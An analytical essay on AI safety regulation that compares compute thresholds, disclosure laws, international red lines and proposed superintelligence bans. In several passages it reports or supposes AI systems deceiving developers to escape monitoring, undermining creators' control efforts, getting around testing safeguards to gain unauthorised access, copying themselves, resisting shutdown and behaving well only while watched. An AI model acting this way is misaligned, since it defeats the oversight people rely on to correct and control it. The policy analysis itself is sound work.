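Adding a cost test makes a compute threshold go out of date faster. If computation also gets 30 per cent cheaper every year, $100 million buys about twice as much of it after two years (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2). Assuming 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2024, a training run costing just under $100 million in 2026 could use about 2 × 10²⁶. Since each operation would achieve nine times as much as in 2024, the model would be as capable as a 2024 model trained with about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. The bill let an agency update the compute threshold from 2027, but not remove the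 cost test.

Newsom wanted lawmakers to consider a system's "actual risks" instead of relying on a compute threshold. That would require some assessment of every model. It is more practical to use compute as a first filter and test only the models above the threshold. If the law requires testing or disclosure, wrongly including a harmless large model wastes some of the developer's time and money, which is tolerable. Newsom was right about the filter's main weakness, which is that it can miss small, dangerous models. The EU partly deals with this by letting the Commission extend the rules to a model below the threshold if its abilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

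A crude filter would be much harder to defend if the remedy were a ban, because banning a harmless model would destroy something valuable.

### One model under three laws

A hypothetical company earned $300 million last year and is training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by the usual rule of thumb. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run takes about 33 million chip-hours and costs $80 million at $2.40 per chip-hour.

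In the EU, the model is 12 times the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, unless it can show that the model is an exception.

The first draft of SB 1047 had no cost test and would have applied to the run, but the final version would not have, because the run cost less than $100 million.

SB 53 covers the model but exempts the company from most duties, because its revenue is under $500 million. The company doesn't have to write a framework or assess the risks. It must still publish a report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

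Suppose the company tests the model anyway and finds that it can guide a novice through making a lethal virus. European law requires the company to reduce the risk. SB 53 lets it release the model unchanged, provided it makes no false or misleading statements about the danger. If the company had earned $600 million, SB 53 would also require it to publish a summary of the finding and follow its own framework, which might or might not rule out the release. SB 1047 would still not have applied, but if training had cost $120 million, the bill would have prohibited releasing the model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

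### Disclosure now, stronger rules later?

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it seem only weakly precautionary. Acting on an uncertain danger is enough for weak precaution, but these laws let a company create a danger as long as it describes the danger accurately. The penalties are also small. BillTrack50 (2025) gives SB 53's maximum as $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a tenth of the price of the training compute, or over $10 million for a run above the $100 million threshold.

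The laws' defenders see disclosure as a way to collect the evidence a stricter law would need. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments can't track or respond to the risks unless developers reveal what their systems can do and how they manage the dangers. In SB 53's findings, the legislature refers to a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and foresees "additional legislation" if smaller companies' models become dangerous. Alan Randall makes the same case for measures that produce knowledge. This argument also answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047 rather well, since lawmakers who want an empirical basis for regulation need a source of data.

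SB 53 produces some information that nobody outside the companies would otherwise have. The summaries about internal use are the best example, because a laboratory can run a dangerous model for months before the public hears of it. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody was hurt, so regulators might learn about near misses.

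Under SB 53, companies choose their own tests, and two frameworks may define a dangerous ability differently, so the results may not be comparable. Developers can redact trade secrets, and the public has no right to see incident reports or the summaries about internal use. Most importantly, SB 53 doesn't specify which findings would justify a stricter rule. The state's annual reviews end in recommendations and reports. If every large developer disclosed that its models could help make biological weapons, the companies' legal duties would stay the same until the legislature passed another law.

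A legislature could close that gap by writing the next step into the disclosure law itself, for example by requiring a developer whose tests show a specified ability to add specified safeguards before release. The "unreasonable risk" clauses in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act partly did this, but in vague terms. Without such a clause, whether disclosure leads to further requirements depends on politics, and the evidence so far is mixed. Illinois added audits less than a year after California's law, but before the disclosure laws had produced much evidence. Congress might also take the decision away from the states. Two House members introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits under a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for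 Frontier AI Governance* (2026). That would extend audits nationwide, but it could also stop a state from acting on what it learned through its own disclosure law.

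## Red lines as fixed prohibitions

Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, a court would have had to decide, one model at a time, whether a risk was "unreasonable". A red line avoids that question because lawmakers or diplomats debate the uncertainty and weigh the risks and benefits only once, when they choose what to forbid.

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule and "drive with reasonable care" a standard. Rules take more work to write, because the drafters have to think through the cases in advance, while standards take more work to apply. Legal economists therefore tend to favour rules for things people do often, such as driving, and standards for things they do rarely. But courts work out what a standard means from past cases, which doesn't help with a disaster that must not happen even once. Red lines, which are rules, may therefore suit catastrophes, even though their rarity seems to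 favour standards.

Red lines and standards will both get some cases wrong. Suppose developers build 100 AI systems that can copy themselves without permission. Ninety are harmless and worth $1 billion each, and the other ten would each cause a disaster. A red line bans all 100, which loses $90 billion of harmless products and prevents every disaster. Under a standard, officials assess each system. If they are right nine times out of ten, they wrongly ban nine harmless systems and wrongly permit one dangerous one. The red line then costs $81 billion more in lost products and prevents one more disaster, so it is better if a disaster costs more than $81 billion. If the officials are right only seven times out of ten, they wrongly ban 27 systems and wrongly permit three. The red line then costs $63 billion more and prevents three more disasters, so it is better if each disaster costs more than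 $21 billion.

The case for a red line gets stronger as the harm gets larger and as officials get worse at predicting which systems will cause it. But red lines can also allow dangerous systems. If ten dangerous systems can't copy themselves but can persuade an employee to copy them, a line against self-copying lets all ten through, while officials who are right nine times out of ten would stop nine.

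### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

Some red lines forbid people to use AI in certain ways, while others forbid AI systems to behave in certain ways. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a short piece by Stuart Russell and eight others, illustrates the difference with surveillance. A law on uses might stop the police from running AI on street cameras. A red line on behaviour would stop an AI assistant from spying on people through their webcams, even when spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request.

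Whether a red line covers uses or behaviours affects who has to prove what. People who break a line on uses normally face penalties afterwards, so a prosecutor has to prove the violation. For dangerous behaviours, Russell and his co-authors also want requirements that a system must meet before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, justifies this on the grounds that fines can't deter a behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. Lines on behaviour are therefore usually much closer to strong precaution.

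The best-known red lines in force prohibit particular uses of AI. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, and its original text bans eight practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

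Some of these bans are more fixed than others. A firm that sells software for detecting boredom in employees can't defend it by showing that it works well or that managers like it. But the ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", so officials have to judge how likely and how severe the harm is. Police may scan faces in public in real time for a few listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, if a judge or an independent authority finds it necessary and proportionate, which makes this rule closer to a licence than to a red line. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, and Article 5 contains no ban on AI systems that copy themselves or help to build weapons.

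### The five lines drawn in Beijing

Most red lines of that sort come from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and the West. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, they called for red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. At the second, in March 2024, they proposed five red lines, which IDAIS published in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

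Under the red line on replication or improvement, a system must not be "able" to copy or improve itself, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The word "able" makes the line very strict, because a model that could copy itself crosses it even if the model never does so and sits on a locked server. The line also requires both approval and assistance, so an AI system that trains its own successor unaided crosses it even if an engineer approved the project.

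**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The word "unduly" makes this a standard that requires judgment, unlike the rules around it. The post on the OECD's site asks whether a persuasive answer would count, or acquiring more computing power to finish a harmless task. It suggests forbidding actions that leave a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That wording is clearer, but an assistant might violate it by installing a useful program.

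**Weapons.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Applying this requires comparing what people can do with and without the system, and the answer depends on the person. An explanation that teaches a virologist nothing might teach a student a great deal. "Actors" presumably also includes governments, so the line would cover a state's own nuclear weapons laboratory, which the nuclear powers seem very unlikely to accept.

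**Cyberattacks.** Under the Beijing line, no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Security companies want models that can break into networks so that the companies can fix the weaknesses, and a model with that ability could probably also carry out an attack. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 political leaders warned in September 2026 that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Whether those AI systems were over the Beijing line depends on how much damage counts as "serious".

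The red line on deception prohibits any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. Tests for those four are reliable only if this line holds. It is also the hardest line to check, because a system that has crossed it can pass the test for deception too.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". They suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as evidence. Governments would register large training runs, and countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules good enough. These proposals are strongly precautionary. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International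 Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

### Thresholds in Seoul, warnings in Venice

Two months later, governments and companies met for an AI summit in Seoul. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told ministers that "we should apply the precautionary principle" because the uncertainty and the stakes were so high, and that this meant agreeing on red lines. He wanted testing in every country with frontier developers and, once a system reached a danger threshold, measures that would apply "until proven safe".

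The companies made a more flexible promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 organisations eventually signed. Each developer would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

That last promise is strong because it covers development as well as release. But "unless adequately mitigated" means that a model may have a dangerous ability if its safeguards are good enough, and deciding whether they are requires the case-by-case judgement that a red line is supposed to remove. Each company also chooses its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. If a model can take a novice halfway to making a biological weapon, one company might call the risk intolerable and another might not, without either breaking its promise.

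In September 2024 the scientists met again in Venice and tried to combine the red lines with the company policies. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that indicate a model may cross or come close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Before deploying a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, defined as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. In effect, this is a licensing scheme for models approaching one of the Beijing red lines.

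The Venice signatories conceded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, which isn't enough to guarantee safety. They therefore asked for money to develop ways to check claims made by developers and, eventually, by other countries, for example with mechanisms built into AI chips.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes their proposal for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) also calls these lines behavioural.

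The move from abilities to actions matters because three of the five Beijing lines forbid an ability, and those lines become harder to comply with as models improve. A very capable model can probably do most of the things on the list. A line on actions permits such a model as long as it doesn't take the forbidden actions. But testers then have to predict what a model will do, which is harder than finding out what it can do, especially if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed.

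The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

### A call for red lines that doesn't name any

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, and more than 90 organisations have signed it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and PauseAI, a group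 that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI.

The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". That definition would be hard to make stricter, but they also say that the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. Leaving out the specifics made it much easier for people who disagree with one another to sign, as it did with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Another statement, a month later, did name superintelligence as something to prohibit.

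The examples on the campaign's website are less absolute than its definition, because each would permit the prohibited activity under some circumstances. They would ban the "uncontrolled" release of hacking agents, weapons that kill without "meaningful human control", and systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without "explicit human authorization". The replication example also omits Beijing's requirement of human assistance, so an AI system could train its successor without human help if somebody had authorised it.

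The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and mean this as a selling point, but it lets the least willing government decide what is on the list. If one country wants autonomous weapons and another wants mass surveillance, the prohibitions on both disappear, and the remaining list may strictly ban only things that nobody was planning to do. Russell and his co-authors foresaw this problem and thought a useful line should be hard enough to comply with that developers have to improve their safety engineering.

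The call has some strength even without specifying the content of the red lines. A government that accepted it would accept that some AI systems are off limits whatever their benefits, which goes further than the Bletchley Declaration. It would also accept outside verification and a deadline. The organisers report that the same six topics came up at all their workshops, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and children's safety. That is encouraging, though people who agree that children's safety needs a red line can still disagree completely about where to put it.

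| Question | Beijing statement | Seoul commitments | Article 5 | Global Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A forbidden ability or action | A threshold the company sets | A listed practice | Left to governments |
| Harm threshold | Catastrophic or existential risk | Severe risk the company finds intolerable | Varies, with "significant harm" for some bans | "Universally unacceptable" risk |
| Remedy | Prohibition | Safeguards, or no development or release | Prohibition and fines | Prohibition, ideally by treaty |
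| Burden of proof | On developers | On the company, to itself | Mostly on the authorities | Left open |
| Standard of proof | "Convincingly demonstrate" | "Adequately mitigated" | Ordinary legal proof | None |
| Lifting condition | None | Adequate safeguards | None, unless legislators amend the law | None |

The three missing lifting conditions are deliberate, because a red line is meant to be permanent.

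### Where the 2026 deadline stands

By late November 2026 governments had not agreed on any international red lines for AI, and they looked very unlikely to do so by the deadline at the end of the year. The organisers had also suggested an easier target for the same date, a UN resolution or joint ministerial statement that would start negotiations on a treaty.

The 22 leaders' statement of 21 September came closest. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched it, and its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada and South Africa. The 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. But the statement isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

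Other initiatives had similar limits. In WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the chair of China's July conference asked for AI agents to have "behavioral boundaries" but didn't propose any. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that in September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he also called for independent verification. On 9 November seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a French appeal under which developers would provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement mentioned no timetable or sanctions. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)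 reports that on 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. That one-year period would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

The most direct test of the "lowest common denominator" came at talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's own examples. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The talks, in their fourteenth year, work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. On 21 November the delegates gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord, without committing to make it binding, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported.

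A group of willing countries could go ahead without the others. The campaign points out that the treaty banning landmines was made this way, without the largest military powers, which refused to join. But a country that gives up landmines makes some place safer whatever the others do, whereas a ban on self-replicating AI could be defeated by one developer outside the treaty releasing a system that spreads everywhere.

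Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the obstacle is growing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful and quotes Chinese premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework "as soon as possible". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That may well be right, but it is a grim prospect for precaution, which means acting before a crisis.

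### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

The campaign's first example would forbid states from delegating "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which gives this ban an unusually good start. States would also give up very little by accepting it, although one that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a machine that retaliates automatically.

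This red line is clear about launch orders, since either a person or a machine gives them. It is much less clear which decisions count as "critical command-and-control decisions", because software may sort the radar signals, identify which ones look like missiles and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject it.

Suppose an AI warning system checks its sensors every minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. That is about one false alarm every two years, or 53 in a century. If real attacks happen at most once a century, at least 98 per cent of the alarms are false. A president who always followed the system's recommendation would start a nuclear war by mistake within a few years, even though launch authority stayed in human hands, as the red line requires.

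Verification is worse, because command systems are among the best-kept secrets any state has, and a technician could change the software an hour after an inspection. There is also little early warning, because a state can decide to hand over the authority without developing any new ability. An outsider might notice that a country was shortening its decision times, but would probably learn about the delegation only if the country announced it. Leaders still have a strong reason to comply, since few of them want to give this power away.

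### When a model can copy itself

By contrast, no leader decides that replication should happen, and people outside government can test for it. According to the post on the OECD's site, replication is easier to define than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

Even so, researchers disagree about whether models have already crossed this line. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in experiments, and concluded that AI had passed the red line. Critics answered that the researchers had asked for the copies and given the models the tools and access they needed. Copying files on a computer that allows it takes much less capability than escaping a guarded one, finding somewhere else to run and avoiding shutdown.

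Much of this dispute depends on how the red line is worded. If it forbids the act of copying without approval, the Fudan models didn't cross it, because the researchers had approved. If it forbids the ability, permission is irrelevant, since a model that can copy itself when told to can presumably also do so without being told. The Beijing statement forbids the ability, but it also mentions human assistance, and setting up the experiment was arguably assistance. Although this line is comparatively easy to define, critics disagreed when a serious group claimed, less than a year after the Beijing meeting, that models had crossed it.

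The UK's AI Security Institute took a more useful approach in 2025, dividing replication into its component tasks and testing models on each. The best models could do many of the simpler tasks but were unreliable at the hardest, and the institute didn't think they could yet spread by themselves in the real world. But scores were rising quickly, and those results are now a poor guide to the latest models. A 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, which the Global Call cites, included expert forecasts that AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027.

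Testing the components matters because a model's success rate on the whole chain can rise very suddenly. Suppose replication takes five steps, all of which a model must complete. If it succeeds at each step 40 per cent of the time, independently, it completes the chain 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). At 60 per cent per step it completes the chain 8 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent, 59 per cent of the time. Evaluators who tested each step would see steady progress even while the model rarely completed the chain, and could set Venice's early-warning threshold at, say, 60 per cent per step.

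A red line on replication does well on early warning and fairly well on clarity, and its results on verification are mixed. A successful test proves that a model can replicate, but a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method or that the model held back.

### Vague, unprovable or easy to move

Critics say many proposed lines are too vague to enforce. The post on the OECD's site acknowledges this problem and proposes that experts define one boundary below which behaviour is certainly acceptable and another above which it is certainly unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This seems workable, but in the meantime someone has to decide whether behaviour in the grey area is forbidden.

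The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants pointed out that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and that this help increases gradually, so any limit on it will look arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but they still save lives. A badly chosen limit, however, could ban useful and ordinary software. One idea at the meeting was to ban all systems that update their own weights in real time, which, read literally, would cover a spam filter that learns from each new message.

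A second objection is that developers can't prove compliance. The post on the OECD's site considers whether the developers of today's large language models could show that their systems won't cross a given line, and concedes that "probably they cannot". Nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough, and people keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. The post concludes that developers would have to start their designs over. It compares the requirement to nuclear power, where an operator has to show an extremely low probability of failure whether or not it knows how to build a plant that safe.

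That position is consistent, and it is the purest example of strong precaution in this literature. But a red line on behaviour, combined with this burden of proof, would ban most current language models. A campaign that describes red lines as the lowest common denominator, and as allowing "safe innovation to continue", should state this more prominently. Otherwise, governments might agree to ban self-replicating AI without realising that the ban would cover the chatbots their civil servants use.

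States would also have to verify one another's compliance. The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 as proof that rivals can cooperate, but that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example because it set up a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong thinks scientists could similarly develop independent checks that don't expose a model's weights, but warns that deciding where to draw the lines will remain political.

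Finally, sceptics expect whoever set a red line to move it once a valuable system reaches it. OpenAI's framework, as the Global Call quotes it, required the company to "halt further development" of models with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Companies can remove such commitments themselves, and several developers have since loosened their policies. Participants at the London meeting expected governments to do something similar by claiming national security exemptions.

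Putting a red line in a treaty makes it harder to move, because the other parties have to agree. It also makes it just as hard to correct a line that turns out to ban something harmless and valuable. The Beijing scientists sensibly addressed part of this problem by proposing to work out how to test for each line before there was "a meaningful risk" of any system crossing it. At that stage no company has a finished product to protect, so people can argue about the definition on its merits. That stage is already over for cyberattacks, and perhaps for replication.

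## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The Global Call for AI Red Lines left it to governments to decide what to forbid. A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under the statement, the prohibition would not be lifted before there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

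The prohibition requires no evidence of danger and has no end date. It continues if scientists keep disagreeing or nobody studies the question. The 2023 pause letter could be read as asking for a pause of only six months, but the statement can't be read that way. The statement is also slightly stricter than it looks, because "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. A government could keep the prohibition even after scientists and the public had both agreed to end it.

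### Consensus and consent

Scientists have to agree that superintelligence "will be" developed safely, not only that it could be. A mathematician might prove that a design is safe, but a company in a hurry could use a different one, so scientists would need confidence in the developers as well as the design.

The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be. If the threshold were 90 per cent, as at Asilomar, slightly more than a tenth of scientists could keep the prohibition in force. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of how far off a consensus was. The median AI expert there put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. If researchers call a technology safe only when they put that risk below 1 per cent, at least half of those experts would not have called AI safe, though they were asked about AI in general rather than superintelligence specifically.

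Public buy-in is democratic consent, not evidence of safety. Even if scientists had shown a superintelligence to be harmless, the public could refuse it because it might take everybody's job, and a dangerous system could be very popular. The demand for buy-in is about who may decide, like the pause letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders. It also partly meets the 2023 call by Gebru and her co-authors for the public to have a say.

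In practice, public consent may depend on scientific consensus. In a poll of American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Some of them would presumably consent once scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

The statement does not say who would certify that either condition has been met. An international panel like the one Bengio chairs could report on scientific opinion, but it would have to decide whether to count researchers at AI companies. Including them would let companies influence the result by hiring, while excluding them would leave out many of the people who know the systems best. Public buy-in would be even harder to certify, because the technology might kill everyone and a referendum in the United States would consult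 only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

### Whether it is really a ban

Russell described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its developers, might cause human extinction. He said it was not a ban, or even a moratorium, in the usual sense. This distinction has some merit, since requiring approval for drugs is not usually called a ban on medicine.

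But a drug company knows which agency to apply to, which trials to run and roughly what counts as success, while a company that wanted to build superintelligence would have nowhere to apply. Russell's description also leaves out public buy-in, which isn't a safety measure. It is probably fairer to describe the signatories as seeking a ban "for now", as in a CBS News headline listed in the references of the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*.

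Critics such as Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, asked how anyone could demonstrate a consensus on safety before building a superintelligence. The most persuasive evidence would come from testing one, which the prohibition forbids anyone to build. Defenders can answer that engineers approve bridges based on theory and smaller structures. That works when the large version behaves like the small one, but AI may not. A system much cleverer than its testers might behave well only while they are watching, and tests on weaker systems can't rule this out.

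If no evidence could ever be good enough, the statement amounts to a permanent ban. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the statement, but someone who fears superintelligence could accept the same argument and conclude that the prohibition should stay.

It is also hard to test whether a company is breaking the prohibition. A laboratory that announces superintelligence as its goal has largely admitted to breaking it, but another could train the same model and call it a research assistant, so a regulator would need something it could measure.

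### Justified confidence, and a limit on compute

In its 2025 research agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, favours an international halt to frontier AI work until there is "justified confidence" that the work can resume without catastrophic risk. Confidence is justified only if the reasons for it are good, so a scientific consensus based on weak arguments would not meet this condition. A sound proof could meet it even if half the field remained unconvinced. Somebody would still have to judge the arguments, and the institute doesn't require public consent. Its proposed halt also begins well short of superintelligence.

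Under the institute's draft international agreement, published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the upper limit. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to put them under monitoring.

A group hiding 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (6.4 × 10¹⁵ in total). The agreement also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, since better methods would let people build more capable AI without exceeding the limit.

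A company can easily check whether a training run exceeds 10²⁴ operations, but by using this threshold the agreement also forbids many harmless models.

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a broad coalition of groups published in March 2026, returns to the earlier statement's approach and would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and democratic buy-in. It also rejects AI designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, and it gives no condition for lifting that ban. Setting conditions for lifting only the first ban makes sense if the authors think that people could control a superintelligence they had built themselves but not one that had built itself.

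### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Act would ban superintelligence permanently, regardless of any later consensus. It would also pause other advanced AI, but only until a new federal department had written rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

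Gizmodo calls superintelligence a nebulous term, and Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, changed their definition within three weeks. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that could easily be modified to do so. In their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, they define superintelligence as a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", and don't mention easy modification.

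The difference between the early summary and Sanders and Casar's later definition is large. A system might beat people in 30 of 100 domains of mental work, equal them in 40 and do worse in the other 30. The early summary would cover this system because it matches or exceeds people in 70 domains, which is surely a broad range, but the later definition would not, because it exceeds them in only 30. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on testing, combines the two tests. It would have officials assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, including this one. If the system improved until it beat people in 60 domains, the later definition would cover it as well. It still wouldn't be superintelligence under the October 2025 statement, which requires AI to outperform everyone at nearly everything.

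The early version would have banned much of what companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Prosecutors could use such a statement as evidence under a "match or exceed" law.

Neither summary specifies which humans a system must outperform to count as superintelligent. A model might beat the average adult at almost every written task and still lose to the best specialist at many of them. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how officials divide mental work into domains. A system that outperforms people at mathematics would do so in one domain if officials treat mathematics as a single domain, but perhaps in twenty if they count its branches separately.

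A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however badly it does at other things. The early summary included "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. "Undermining" could have covered a system that was good at propaganda. Nobody can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with replication.

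### Six traits that today's models may have

The Act's most immediate effects would come from its rules on systems short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. Internal use would count as deployment.

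The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds an AI's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Reason objects that this would outlaw the models frontier laboratories already use. On the quoted wording, that objection is hard to answer. When the bill's sponsors introduced it, they said that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account current models have at least two of the forbidden traits. The trait of deceiving humans may cover even more models, since almost any chatbot will write a convincing lie if asked.

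Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is looking forward to medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also predicts that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both may be right, because many AI systems don't hack, deceive or do research. But the bill could still prohibit the most capable general-purpose models.

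The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could perhaps keep a model once it had removed the forbidden trait. For superintelligence itself, the department would supervise only destruction. But researchers may not be able to remove a language model's ability to deceive without making the model useless. If they can't, the ban on precursors is as absolute for language models as the ban on superintelligence.

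This part of the Act is far more precautionary than the main ban. "Could lead to" is a low threshold, and a prosecutor would not have to show that a model had harmed anyone or was close to superintelligence.

### A pause that ends when rules exist

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

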